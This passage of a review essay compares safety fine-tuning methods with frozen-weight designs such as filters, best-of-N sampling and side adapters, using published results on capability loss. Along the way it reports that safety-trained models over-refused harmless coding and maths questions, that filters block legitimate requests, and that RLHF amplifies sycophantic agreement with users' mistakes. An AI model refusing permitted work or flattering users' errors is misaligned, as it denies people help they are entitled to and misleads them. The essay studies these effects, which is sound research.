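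They do report how much the weights moved. Full training changed most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model in the equivalent of 40 to 100 independent directions, although one was enough to teach refusal. To explain why the extra directions do harm, they analyse a linear model that learns an old task and then a new one. In the new data, the inputs used by the old task contain only faint noise. The old weights turn this noise into small errors, so full training eventually erases them. LoRA has only $r$ directions to use, and it uses them on the new task first. If the new task needs $r_{\text{new}}$ directions, any left over go towards erasing the old one:

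$$\text{loss on the old task} \;\lesssim\; C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $C$ is the loss of a model that has completely forgotten the old task, and $d_{\text{old}}$ measures how many directions the old skill is spread over. With one spare direction, the bound is below 1% of $C$ if $d_{\text{old}}$ is 118.5, but 83% of $C$ if $d_{\text{old}}$ is 1.2.

The theory predicts that LoRA will protect a complex skill better than a simple one. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found some support for this with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary tuned model, where LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and instruction following. But this model was also much smaller than the others, and nobody has measured whether instruction following is simpler in the sense the theory requires.

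Part of the safety tax may come from models refusing harmless questions rather than from lost reasoning ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention in an appendix that the fully trained models often refused coding problems unless the test started the answer for them. DirectRefusal contains no harmless requests, so a model trained on it could easily learn to refuse in general. *Safety Tax* doesn't report how often its models refused mathematics and science questions, so it is unclear how much of its result refusals explain.

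### Training on the model's own answers

One result in *Safety Tax* points to another remedy. The DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA when trained on SafeChain, whose examples came from a larger DeepSeek reasoning model. Huang, Hu and colleagues conjecture that training does less damage when the data resemble what the model already writes. (It also became only slightly safer, so this is weak evidence.)

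Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea much more thoroughly in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained already tuned Llama and Qwen models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on one of three tasks each (following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles). They compared training on fixed answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model on answers it has just generated and rewards the correct ones. They measured the average drop in performance across the other tasks, a further mathematics test and two safety tests.

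Training Llama 3.1 8B on fixed answers raised instruction following by 25.2 points but caused a loss of 27.8 points elsewhere. GRPO raised it by 18.4 points, with a loss of 3.4. When the target was general knowledge, GRPO produced the larger gain (14.6 points against 11.1) and no loss elsewhere, while training on fixed answers caused a loss of 38.5 points. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with smaller losses overall. Some of the lost points were on safety tests, so the drops don't measure lost capability alone.

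Chen and colleagues then tested which part of reinforcement learning protects the model from forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except for Llama on instruction following. A simpler algorithm that doesn't score answers relative to one another learned less but still forgot little. The source of the data mattered most. A model still forgot a lot when it generated all its training answers once, at the start, but ordinary supervised training caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new answers before each pass over the data.

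A plausible reason is that training on fixed examples forces a model to assign probability to answers it would rarely write, which takes probability away from its other answers. Training on its own answers mostly shifts probability between things it already does. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated model whose outputs form two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Fitting fixed examples lowered the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12, while learning from its own samples left the old hump largely intact. When the model had only one hump, the order reversed, with overlap falling by 0.64 for fixed examples and 0.70 for the model's own samples. The argument therefore depends on language models being more like the two-hump case.

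None of the target tasks was safety. In earlier RLHF experiments, InstructGPT and the OpenLLaMA model that Lin and colleagues studied both trained on their own current answers, but this did not prevent the alignment tax. Those experiments used a learned reward model, whereas Chen and colleagues rewarded answers that a program could check. A learned reward can keep pulling a model towards a style that people like, even when the model trains on its own answers.

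*SAVeR²* (2026) uses checkable rewards for safety training. It fine-tunes a reasoning model to think about safety, selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and then applies reinforcement learning with several of these rewards.

### Steering updates away from general skills

Safety training may damage a skill because both depend on the same weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, try to remove the conflicting part of each update. Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the gradient of the model's loss on some general task, which points in the direction in weight space that raises this loss fastest. A small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights alters the loss by about $g_{\text{ref}} \cdot \Delta\theta$, so a change at right angles to $g_{\text{ref}}$ leaves the loss the same to a first approximation.

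Their method, OGPSA, computes such gradients on small sets of general examples and combines them into a matrix $U$ of perpendicular directions. It then subtracts from each safety gradient $g$ the part that lies along them:

$$\tilde g = g - U U^{\top} g$$

The main experiments protect only two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and 100 to 200 examples are enough to estimate each. The directions shift as the model trains, so during DPO the method recomputes them every five steps. The protection is narrow, so accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell to 1.9% when only the helpfulness direction was protected. When both were protected, it was 3.4%, about the same as before training.

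Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with other remedies on two tuned models, which they trained for safety with supervised examples and then DPO. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and a higher StrongREJECT score means a safer model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: IFEval | MMLU | StrongREJECT | Llama 3.1 8B: IFEval | MMLU | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.3 | 73.5 | 44.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 56.6 |
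| Ordinary | 51.9 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 99.9 |
| Weight averaging | 60.4 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 62.1 | 70.2 | 83.3 |
| LoRA | 29.4 | 64.8 | 100.0 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 99.9 |
| General data mixed in | 56.9 | 70.9 | 73.2 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 75.7 |
| OGPSA | 64.0 | 70.6 | 97.1 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 94.5 |

On Qwen, OGPSA nearly eliminated the loss in instruction following while matching the safety of ordinary training, but MMLU fell almost three points, more than with ordinary training. With OGPSA, Llama still lost almost ten points on IFEval and ended up somewhat less safe than with ordinary training, scoring 45.8 against 59.4 on WildChat, one of the paper's safety tests.

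Averaging preserved more of Llama's instruction following but lost much of the safety gain. LoRA did far worse than ordinary training on both models. This fits the limit that Xue and Mirzasoleiman found on ordinary tuned models, and it shows that low rank alone doesn't make an update harmless.

Sun and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak attack on Qwen. It succeeded 54% of the time after ordinary DPO and 24% after DPO with OGPSA. This is only one attack, but protecting Qwen's skills didn't weaken its resistance to it.

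Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, NSPO, projects safety updates into the null space of general tasks. A weight change in this space gives zero when multiplied by the model's internal representations of those tasks, so the layer's output on them stays the same. They report better safety than existing methods with no loss of accuracy in mathematics, coding or instruction following. They also prove that the method preserves the original capabilities, a stronger claim than Sun and colleagues make for OGPSA. The guarantee can't extend beyond what is covered by the sample of general tasks used to define the null space.

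### Choosing the preference data

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, examine which pairs of answers in the preference data cause the loss, whereas the remedies so far leave that data unchanged. For each pair, they compare the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer. If the model already strongly favours the preferred answer, training on that pair changes the weights without teaching it much. If it strongly favours the rejected one, reversing the preference takes a large change to the weights.

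To test this, they sorted the pairs into five groups of equal size and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each. Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps lowered average capability by 0.08 points, and training on those with the largest gaps lowered it by 3.48. The model also learned less about people's preferences from the pairs with the largest gaps. Large differences in length between the two answers also lowered capability, but by less.

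Their selection method, BALIGN, combines these two measures with a third, the vocabulary overlap between a pair and general test material. It keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. The next table shows the results for Llama trained on harmlessness data, with capability averaged over five benchmarks. Selective DPO is an earlier selection method that does not try to limit forgetting.

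| Data used | Capability lost (points) |
|---|---|
| All pairs, standard DPO | 5.42 |
| 5%, Selective DPO | 5.41 |
| 5%, random | 1.08 |
| 5%, BALIGN | 0.93 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the loss was 1.49 points with all the data and 0.13 with BALIGN. Random selection achieved nearly all of that reduction, so most of it came from training on less data. Careful selection mattered more for what the model learned: BALIGN raised preference accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 7.0 for the random sample and 8.7 for the full data. Selective DPO shows that a small dataset can do as much damage as the full one if it contains the wrong pairs.

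Preference accuracy is a weak measure of safety. It is the share of unseen answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The model doesn't write a response, so the score doesn't show whether it would refuse a dangerous request. Even after BALIGN, Llama ranked only 56% of the harmlessness pairs correctly.

### Freezing as the end of a scale

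All these remedies limit how far training can move the model, but in different ways. Averaging pulls the weights back towards their starting point, LoRA restricts the directions in which they can move, and projection blocks the directions most likely to do harm. Training on fresh samples keeps the model close to its existing behaviour, and data selection leaves out pairs that would require large or useless changes. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, which is even closer to a frozen design because it freezes the parameters most important for reasoning and applies safety training to the rest.

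Each remedy gives back the original model at its limit, when $\alpha$ or the LoRA rank is zero, projection blocks every direction, or no training data remain. The model then forgets nothing, but training has added no safety either, so an external component has to supply all of it. A frozen design is worthwhile if that component has fewer drawbacks than the small weight changes that would achieve the same safety.

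For 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, that loss now looks modest but uneven. The best result at matched safety is OGPSA on Qwen, which lost less than half a point on instruction following, about three points on MMLU and five on a test of robustness to altered wording. On Llama, the same method left a much larger loss and did not fully match the safety of ordinary training. Low-rank training of reasoning models appears to leave only a small loss, but without jailbreak tests it is hard to know how well the safety holds up.

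The safety-training experiments on reasoning models, and those by Sun and Kim and their colleagues, started from models that developers had already tuned. Their results therefore show what a developer could save by freezing a tuned model, not one that has only been pretrained.

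## Does freezing the weights remove the tax in principle?

The RLHF objective depends only on how probable each answer is, not on the weights, so its best solution is the same whatever system produces the answers. Designers can therefore aim for that solution either by fine-tuning a model or by putting a suitable component around a frozen one. If reaching it means losing some capability, both designs lose it.

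### The ideal answer distribution

Let $p_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In this notation, with reward $r(x,y)$ and penalty weight $\beta$ as before, the objective for one prompt is

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

and the distribution that maximizes it is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

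where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer whose reward is higher by $\beta$ becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the answers with the highest reward among those the starting model could already give, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof. Rearranging the formula for $p^*$ gives $r = \beta \log(p^*/p_0) + \beta \log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

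$$J(p) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term is the same for every $p$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the only maximum.

Suppose a user's question contains a false belief. A frozen model answers correctly 50% of the time, wrongly agrees with the user 30% of the time and refuses 20% of the time. The reward model has learned people's preference for agreement, so it scores the agreeable answer 1 and everything else 0. With $\beta = 1$, the weight of the agreeable answer rises from 0.30 to $0.30e \approx 0.82$, and dividing by the new total of about 1.52 gives the second row of the table. The third row comes from best-of-two sampling, which draws two answers from the frozen model and keeps the one with the higher reward, breaking ties at random.

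| | Correct | Wrong but agreeable | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Ideal RLHF result | 33% | 54% | 13% |
| Best of two | 35% | 51% | 14% |

At least one of two samples is agreeable with probability $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$, and the other two kinds of answer share the remaining 49% in their original ratio. Best-of-two changes no weights, yet it lowers accuracy by 15 points, compared with 17 for ideal RLHF.

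Real reward models can produce the same effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that ideal RLHF makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's answers. They also added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions and found that public reward models scored agreement higher on average than correction for roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts. On those prompts, drawing more samples from a frozen instruction-tuned model and keeping the highest-scoring one increased agreement with the mistake, while on the rest it reduced agreement.

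### Reaching the same target with fixed weights

Best-of-two happens to match the ideal RLHF result exactly in this example, though for $\beta \approx 1.13$ instead of 1, because the reward takes only two values. In general the match is approximate. If no two answers have the same reward, the distribution after keeping the best of $N$ samples is

$$p_N(y \mid x) = N\, p_0(y \mid x)\, U(y)^{N-1}$$

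where $U(y)$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. This is an ideal RLHF distribution too, with $\log U$ as the reward and $1/\beta = N-1$. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use this connection to show that RLHF with a log-rank reward recovers a known method of training a model to imitate best-of-$N$. Best-of-$N$ therefore responds to the order of the rewards but ignores how far apart they are.

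*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for a single-step output with no ties, best-of-$N$ and RLHF with the original reward agree exactly only if the rewards follow one family of distributions. In that family, the share of answers scoring at most $\ell$ grows exponentially with $\ell$ up to a maximum reward.

The two methods also converge as outputs get longer, under strong assumptions. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues proved this in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) for a model that picks each token independently of the earlier ones and a reward that adds up token by token. In their illustration, with three possible symbols and sequences of ten, the best of about three samples had an average mix of symbols very close to the optimum. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to models in which each step depends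 on the one before. The reward still has to be a sum over neighbouring steps, and it is hard to express a judgement of whether a whole answer is true or dangerous that way. Their theorem also shows only that the divergence *per token* goes to zero, so the total divergence over a long answer might not.

A more practical obstacle is the number of samples, which grows exponentially with the length of the output. For an output of $m$ tokens and an allowed divergence of $\delta$ per token, the proofs use $N = e^{m\delta}$ samples. In Yang and colleagues' example, $\delta = 0.11$, which gives three samples for ten tokens and about 60,000 for a hundred.

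Another result in the same paper needs none of these assumptions and matters more here. Take any system $q$ that departs from the starting model no further than $p^*$ does, as measured by KL divergence, and whose expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*) \le \epsilon/\beta$$

If $\epsilon/\beta$ is 0.02, a standard inequality implies that the probability of a correct answer differs by at most ten percentage points between $q$ and $p^*$. So if the ideal distribution greatly reduces accuracy, a frozen design that earns almost all the reward within the same divergence can't avoid most of that reduction.

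A decoding rule can also target $p^*$ during generation. Sampling from it exactly would require multiplying the probability of each possible next token by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over every way of finishing the answer. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that this is infeasible because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Practical methods have to estimate the average or work with complete samples. "Soft" best-of-$N$, for example, picks one of $N$ samples with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. Khalaf and colleagues' method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of samples. When rewards are uniformly distributed, it needs at most 0.007 more KL divergence than $p^*$ to reach the same expected reward. *Revisiting scaling laws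 for reward optimization* (2026) approximates $p^*$ by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt.

All these methods depend on what the frozen model already does. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, consider a model that gives a good answer with probability at least $\gamma$. To have at least one good answer among the samples with probability $1-\epsilon$, it is enough to draw

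$$k \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

To keep the chance of drawing no good answer to at most 1%, 10 samples are enough if half the model's answers are good, and 461 are enough if one in a hundred is. The system must then recognize the good one. A pretrained model that often continues a question with more questions will have a low $\gamma$ for direct answers. Freezing a tuned model instead raises $\gamma$, but $p_0$ then lacks whatever capability the tuning removed. Fine-tuning does most of its search during training, while a sampling method repeats the search for every request.

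### Intended change, wrong judgment and spillover

It helps to separate the reward that the developer meant from the one the system uses. Let $p^{\circ}$ be the ideal distribution for the intended reward, $p^*$ the ideal distribution for the actual reward and $q$ the finished system. If $C$ is the average score on a capability test, the alignment tax is

$$C(p_0) - C(q) = \underbrace{C(p_0) - C(p^{\circ})}_{\text{intended change}} + \underbrace{C(p^{\circ}) - C(p^*)}_{\text{wrong judgment}} + \underbrace{C(p^*) - C(q)}_{\text{missing the target}}$$

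The intended change is a loss the developer would accept even if everything worked. If the system ought to refuse 5 of 100 chemistry questions, a system that behaves perfectly scores up to five points lower. Wrong judgment covers errors in the reward model or safety classifier. The last term covers any gap between the real system's distribution and its target, from causes such as too few samples or incomplete training. Spillover is the part of this gap that occurs on inputs unrelated to safety.

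In the worked example, suppose the developer meant to reward correct answers. Ideal RLHF would then have raised accuracy from 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 points. The mistaken reward loses 40 points, and best-of-two recovers 2 because it falls slightly short of the mistaken target. The net loss is 15 points.

Only the last term depends on the weights. The other two depend on the starting model's answers and the two rewards, so freezing that model and keeping the same reward leaves both terms unchanged.

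The ideal distribution has no spillover. If every answer to a translation request gets the same reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ cancels out and $p^* = p_0$ for that request. Real training causes spillover because the same weights serve every prompt, so a change made for safety can also alter answers to unrelated prompts. Freezing the weights guarantees only that this won't happen, but that may be quite valuable. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions in which useful, harmful and safety training move the weights. Every pair overlapped more than random directions would. In models already tuned for safety, the strongest overlap was between the useful and safety updates. If safety has no region of its own in the weights, it will be hard to train for safety without disturbing anything else.

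However, an added component can cause its own spillover. Suppose a developer steers a frozen model by adding a vector for caution, and that vector has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction for another value. One unit of steering for caution then also moves the model 0.3 units along the other direction. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) removes this spillover by multiplying the requested steering strengths by the inverse of the matrix of cosines. The correction is exact for the directions in the matrix, but it doesn't protect a skill whose direction the developer hasn't included.

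### A filter as the limiting case

A filter fits the same scheme if allowed answers get a reward of zero and flagged answers get a penalty that grows without limit. In the limit, the ideal distribution gives flagged answers zero probability and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. A system can achieve this by resampling until an answer passes. A blocking filter instead replaces every flagged answer with a refusal, which moves all the flagged probability to the refusal.

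Suppose a classifier in the earlier example catches every wrong but agreeable answer and nothing else. Sampling again gives 71% correct answers and 29% refusals. Blocking gives 50% correct answers and 50% refusals. Neither method lowers accuracy, but only sampling again replaces some of the bad answers with correct ones.

If the classifier also flags one in ten correct answers, blocking lowers accuracy from 50% to 45%. A blocking output filter always lowers accuracy by the probability that an answer is both correct and flagged. Some of this loss may be intended, since a correct answer can be dangerous. The rest comes from false positives, which count as wrong judgment, not spillover.

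### Young's irreducible tax

A better reward model or classifier would reduce errors of judgment, which raises the question of how much of the tax any method could avoid. Young answers it in terms of the tax rate $\tau$, the overlap between a model's safety direction and its capability directions. Suppose alignment can shift the activations by a distance of at most $B$, a limit that Young derives from the KL penalty. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is then

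$$\Delta S_{\text{free}} = B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

Because of the square root, the tradeoff is milder than the phrase "tax rate" suggests. Even at $\tau = 0.5$, a developer can get 71% of the maximum safety gain without losing any capability.

Young then splits the rate into a part fixed by the data and a part that shrinks as the model gets wider:

$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}, \qquad \tau_0 = \sum_i \gamma_i^2$$

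Here $d$ is the number of values in the activation and $m'$ is the number of capabilities with no real connection to safety. These capabilities overlap with the safety direction only because the model has to fit many features into limited space. The irreducible part, $\tau_0$, comes from capabilities whose overlap $\gamma_i$ with safety would remain at any width. Young's examples are persuasive writing, which uses much the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry, which draws on the same knowledge as dangerous synthesis. Arithmetic and translation should belong to the part that shrinks with width.

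With one capability at $\gamma = 0.2$ and 40 unrelated ones, the tax rate falls from about 0.050 at a width of 4,096 to about 0.042 at a width of 16,384. Almost all of the remaining tax is irreducible.

The $m'/d$ term assumes that unrelated capabilities point in random directions, and Young concedes that in real models they don't. If the number of unrelated capabilities grows in proportion to the width, their part of the tax doesn't shrink. The general proof also needs the capability directions to be almost perpendicular. If the directions are packed at random, their number must stay well below the square root of the width, which is 64 for a width of 4,096. The theory covers small shifts and average inputs, so it doesn't describe the tax of resisting deliberate attacks.

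Its main assumption is that linear directions capture safety and capability. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) gives a reason to expect some unavoidable overlap between the two, because a model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it and uses the same understanding to be helpful. The paper also cites work that found no clear evidence of a part of the activation space devoted only to safety, so a single safety direction seems like a simplification.

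Young reports no experiments. He shows that weight averaging, LoRA and Niu and colleagues' null-space method fit the theory, but doesn't count this as evidence, because any theory with a sliding trade-off would fit them too. He proposes testing the theory by measuring the angles before alignment training, predicting which skills will decline most, and repeating this across models of different widths.

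Existing data can't replace that test. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed how safety properties change with scale and found that most comparisons used two to five model sizes. It found no paper that directly measured how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with size. One result in the review may point to an irreducible tax. In Anthropic's 2021 experiment with prompted models, whose weights had not changed, the loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, didn't depend on size. But the loss may also have occurred because a long prompt is awkward on a word-prediction test.

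Young's irreducible part of the tax doesn't apply directly to a filter, because a filter doesn't change the model's activations. But a filter has a similar limit. If a student and a poisoner send the same chemistry question, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone.

### The best case for freezing

A defender of frozen designs can accept all of this and still prefer them, because they make mistakes easier to find and undo. If a filter blocks nursing students, the developer can adjust or remove it the same day, and the original model is still intact. The developer can also log everything the filter flags and estimate the false positives from a sample. Spillover from training is harder to find because it could affect any skill, including ones nobody thought to test. Khalaf and colleagues note that sampling methods also let a developer move between stronger and weaker alignment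 without fine-tuning a new model for each setting.

The most important advantage is that unflagged requests reach an unchanged model. If a filter flags 1% of ordinary requests, the other 99% get the same answers as they would without it. Fine-tuning can change the answer to any request, even if the average loss in performance is small.

This argument is strong for filters but weaker for designs that usually act on every request, such as best-of-$N$, steering and fixed prompts. Reversibility isn't unique to freezing, since a developer can keep the old weights after fine-tuning or store a LoRA correction separately and detach it. And if the frozen model was tuned, any alignment tax from that tuning still affects unflagged requests.

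## What do side-by-side tests of frozen and fine-tuned designs show?

In theory, freezing a model's weights protects it only against spillover, so experiments have to show how much that protection helps. A fair test would start the frozen and fine-tuned designs from the same model, train them on the same safety data, bring them to the same level of safety and compare what they can still do. Few published tests meet all these conditions. Pan and colleagues argue that training-free methods preserve knowledge better, but even they list maintaining general capabilities among the field's open problems. The closest match is the work on side adapters that Krishna and colleagues at Apple released in May 2025 and later expanded for ICLR 2026.

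### Apple's side adapters

The basic adapter, called LST (for "ladder side-tuning"), is a scaled-down version of the main model that runs alongside it. It reads the frozen model's activations at every layer but sends nothing back, so the main model computes exactly what it would have computed alone. The adapter gives its own score to every possible next token, and the system mixes the two sets of scores:

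$$p = \text{softmax}\big[\lambda\, z_{\text{main}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{adapter}}\big]$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the user gets the frozen model's answer. At $\lambda = 0$, the adapter alone determines the output, though it still uses the frozen model's activations. A developer can change $\lambda$ at any time without retraining.

The first LST adapter wrote poorly, so Krishna and colleagues built two others. One, LST+, learns to correct the main model's scores instead of learning to write whole answers. The other design duplicates the main model's last two layers and trains only the copies, so it starts out writing as well as the main model.

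They then added a small side adapter that classifies each request as safe or unsafe. If it labels a request safe, it sets $\lambda$ to 1 and the frozen model answers as usual. Otherwise, the alignment adapter takes over.

Krishna and colleagues used Zephyr-7B as their main model and Zephyr with a LoRA update as the fine-tuned comparison. They trained every version with DPO on the same Anthropic preference data. They measured safety with StrongREJECT, where lower scores are safer (in Sun and colleagues' scores, higher is safer), and general ability with MT-Bench, in which another language model grades two-turn conversations.

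| Design | Acts on | Reduction in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | Every request | 93% | 90% |
| LST+ | Every request | 45% | 91% |
| Duplicated layers | Every request | 86% | 92% |
| LST+ with classifier | Flagged requests | 93% | 98% |
| Duplicated layers with classifier | Flagged requests | 81% | 100% |

The adapters that acted on every request lost 8% or 9% of the MT-Bench score, almost as much as LoRA, and were less safe. The loss was small only when the classifier kept them from acting on ordinary requests, so most of the improvement came from acting selectively.

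A fine-tuned design could also act selectively. A developer could store the LoRA correction separately and apply it only to flagged requests, which should protect MT-Bench scores in much the same way. This would take more computation, because the system would have to process each flagged request again with the changed weights. The comparison doesn't include such a system, so it is better evidence that selectivity helps than that freezing does.

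Fine-tuning can also become somewhat selective without a classifier. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found that refusal training with LoRA shifted a model's activations away from the original's less than full fine-tuning did on harmless requests, and more on jailbreaks. This selectivity is desirable, although LoRA still changes something on every input.

### What the classifier got wrong

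The expanded version of the Apple paper adds MMLU and JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, for LoRA and the two switched designs.

| Model | MMLU | Safe on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 51.2% | 15% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 46.0% | 66% |
| LST+ with classifier | 48.7% | 74% |
| Duplicated layers with classifier | 50.2% | 55% |

The MMLU scores give a lower bound on the classifier's false positive rate. Krishna and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so unflagged questions should get the same answers as they would from the original model, and any loss must come from flagged questions. LST+ lost 2.5 points, so the classifier flagged at least 2.5% of ordinary exam questions. The duplicated layers lost only one point with a classifier of the same design, presumably because they answered the wrongly flagged questions better.

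None of the four benchmarks focuses on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. A classifier would probably make more mistakes on those requests, so the alignment tax would be higher for the people who send them.

The classifier also seems to have missed some harmful requests. The duplicated layers reduced the StrongREJECT score by 86% when they were always active, but by only 81% when the classifier controlled them.

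LST+ had the opposite result, improving from 45% to 93%, but the two figures come from different settings. The always-on version ran at $\lambda = 0.4$ because its writing deteriorated quickly below that, while the switched version ran at $\lambda = 0$. StrongREJECT gives a low score to any unhelpful answer, including a garbled one, and JailbreakBench might well count a garbled answer as safe too, so some of the apparent safety may come from garbled answers. The duplicated layers are cleaner evidence because they still produce good text at full strength. They kept more of Zephyr's ability than LoRA did but were somewhat less safe.

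The fine-tuned model used ordinary LoRA with DPO, without weight averaging, projection or careful data selection, any of which might have reduced its 10% loss. All the results come from one 7-billion-parameter model that had already been tuned before Apple froze it, so they leave out the alignment tax of that earlier tuning.

### Two frozen methods that did worse

If selectivity matters this much, frozen methods that act on every request should do badly on ordinary work. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods in *ENCHTABLE*, using a version of Llama 3 8B already fine-tuned for programming. Self-Reminder adds a standing safety instruction to every request. SafeDecoding restricts which tokens the model can choose. Wu and colleagues also trained the same model with DPO, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA.

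The table pairs methods that ended up about equally safe. The coding score averages two versions of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and the unsafe rate averages four sets of harmful requests.

| Method | Weights | Coding problems solved | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 67.4% | 80.2% |
| Self-Reminder | Frozen | 43.3% | 26.4% |
| DPO, all weights | Changed | 60.1% | 25.6% |
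| SafeDecoding | Frozen | 53.1% | 47.7% |
| DPO, LoRA | Changed | 65.0% | 52.6% |

Self-Reminder lost 24 points on coding, while full DPO lost about 7 for the same safety. SafeDecoding lost 14 points and LoRA between 2 and 3, although LoRA was slightly less safe. (These unsafe rates are averages of the individual test scores. Wu and colleagues print 27.7% for Self-Reminder and 49.7% for SafeDecoding, which their own scores don't support.)

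This comparison covers only one model and one skill, and it comes from researchers promoting a rival method, who may not have put much effort into optimizing the frozen designs. It is also unclear how much of the coding loss came from refusals and how much from worse code. But the gaps are large enough to show that a design that leaves every base weight unchanged can have a larger alignment tax than ordinary fine-tuning.

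Wu and colleagues' own method, which changes the programming model's weights without retraining it, did better than all four. They train a safe model with the same architecture to answer harmful requests, and use the difference in weights between the safe and harmful versions as a "safety vector". They then add a scaled copy of this vector to the programming model's weights. The resulting model solved 64.7% of the coding problems and gave unsafe answers to 4.6% of the harmful requests.

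### Choosing answers with a reward model

Best-of-$N$ sampling and reward-guided decoding come closest to the theory, because they have the same target as RLHF but keep the weights fixed. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared these two methods with two fine-tuning methods. They instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with three billion parameters and started every method from the resulting models.

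Their frozen systems rank answers by a helpfulness reward $r$ minus a penalty for harm $c$:

$$r_\mu(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mu\, c(x,y)$$

$\mu$ sets the penalty for harm. Chittepu and colleagues use a small set of prompts to search for the lowest penalty that keeps average harm within the chosen limit, because a higher one would reduce helpfulness unnecessarily. The constraint comes from Safe RLHF, which pursues the same goal by fine-tuning the model's weights.

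The test used 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and separate reward and cost models to score the responses. For Llama, Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety. Best-of-$N$, the best frozen method, was more helpful than SafeDPO, a version of DPO with a safety constraint, and about as harmless. The methods that guided each token made the starting model safer but less helpful.

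When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, Safe RLHF still led and best-of-$N$ was about level with SafeDPO. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed as $\mu$ varied. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so both ratings may have been measuring general quality.

Token-level guidance is harder because it requires scoring an answer before the model has finished writing it. One of the weaker methods used a reward model trained only on complete answers. The strongest, CD-Q, learned to predict the eventual reward from a partial answer.

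The BeaverTails prompts don't test mathematics, translation or programming, so the experiment provides little evidence about spillover. It mainly shows that a fine-tuned model can reach a better compromise than a frozen one on safety-related requests.

### A trained layer below a frozen model

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) put the new component at the bottom of the model instead of alongside it. They instruction-tuned several pretrained models, froze them, and inserted a copy of each model's first layer before the original. They set some of the copy's weights to zero so that it initially passed its input through unchanged. Then they trained only the copy, using DPO on general preference data.

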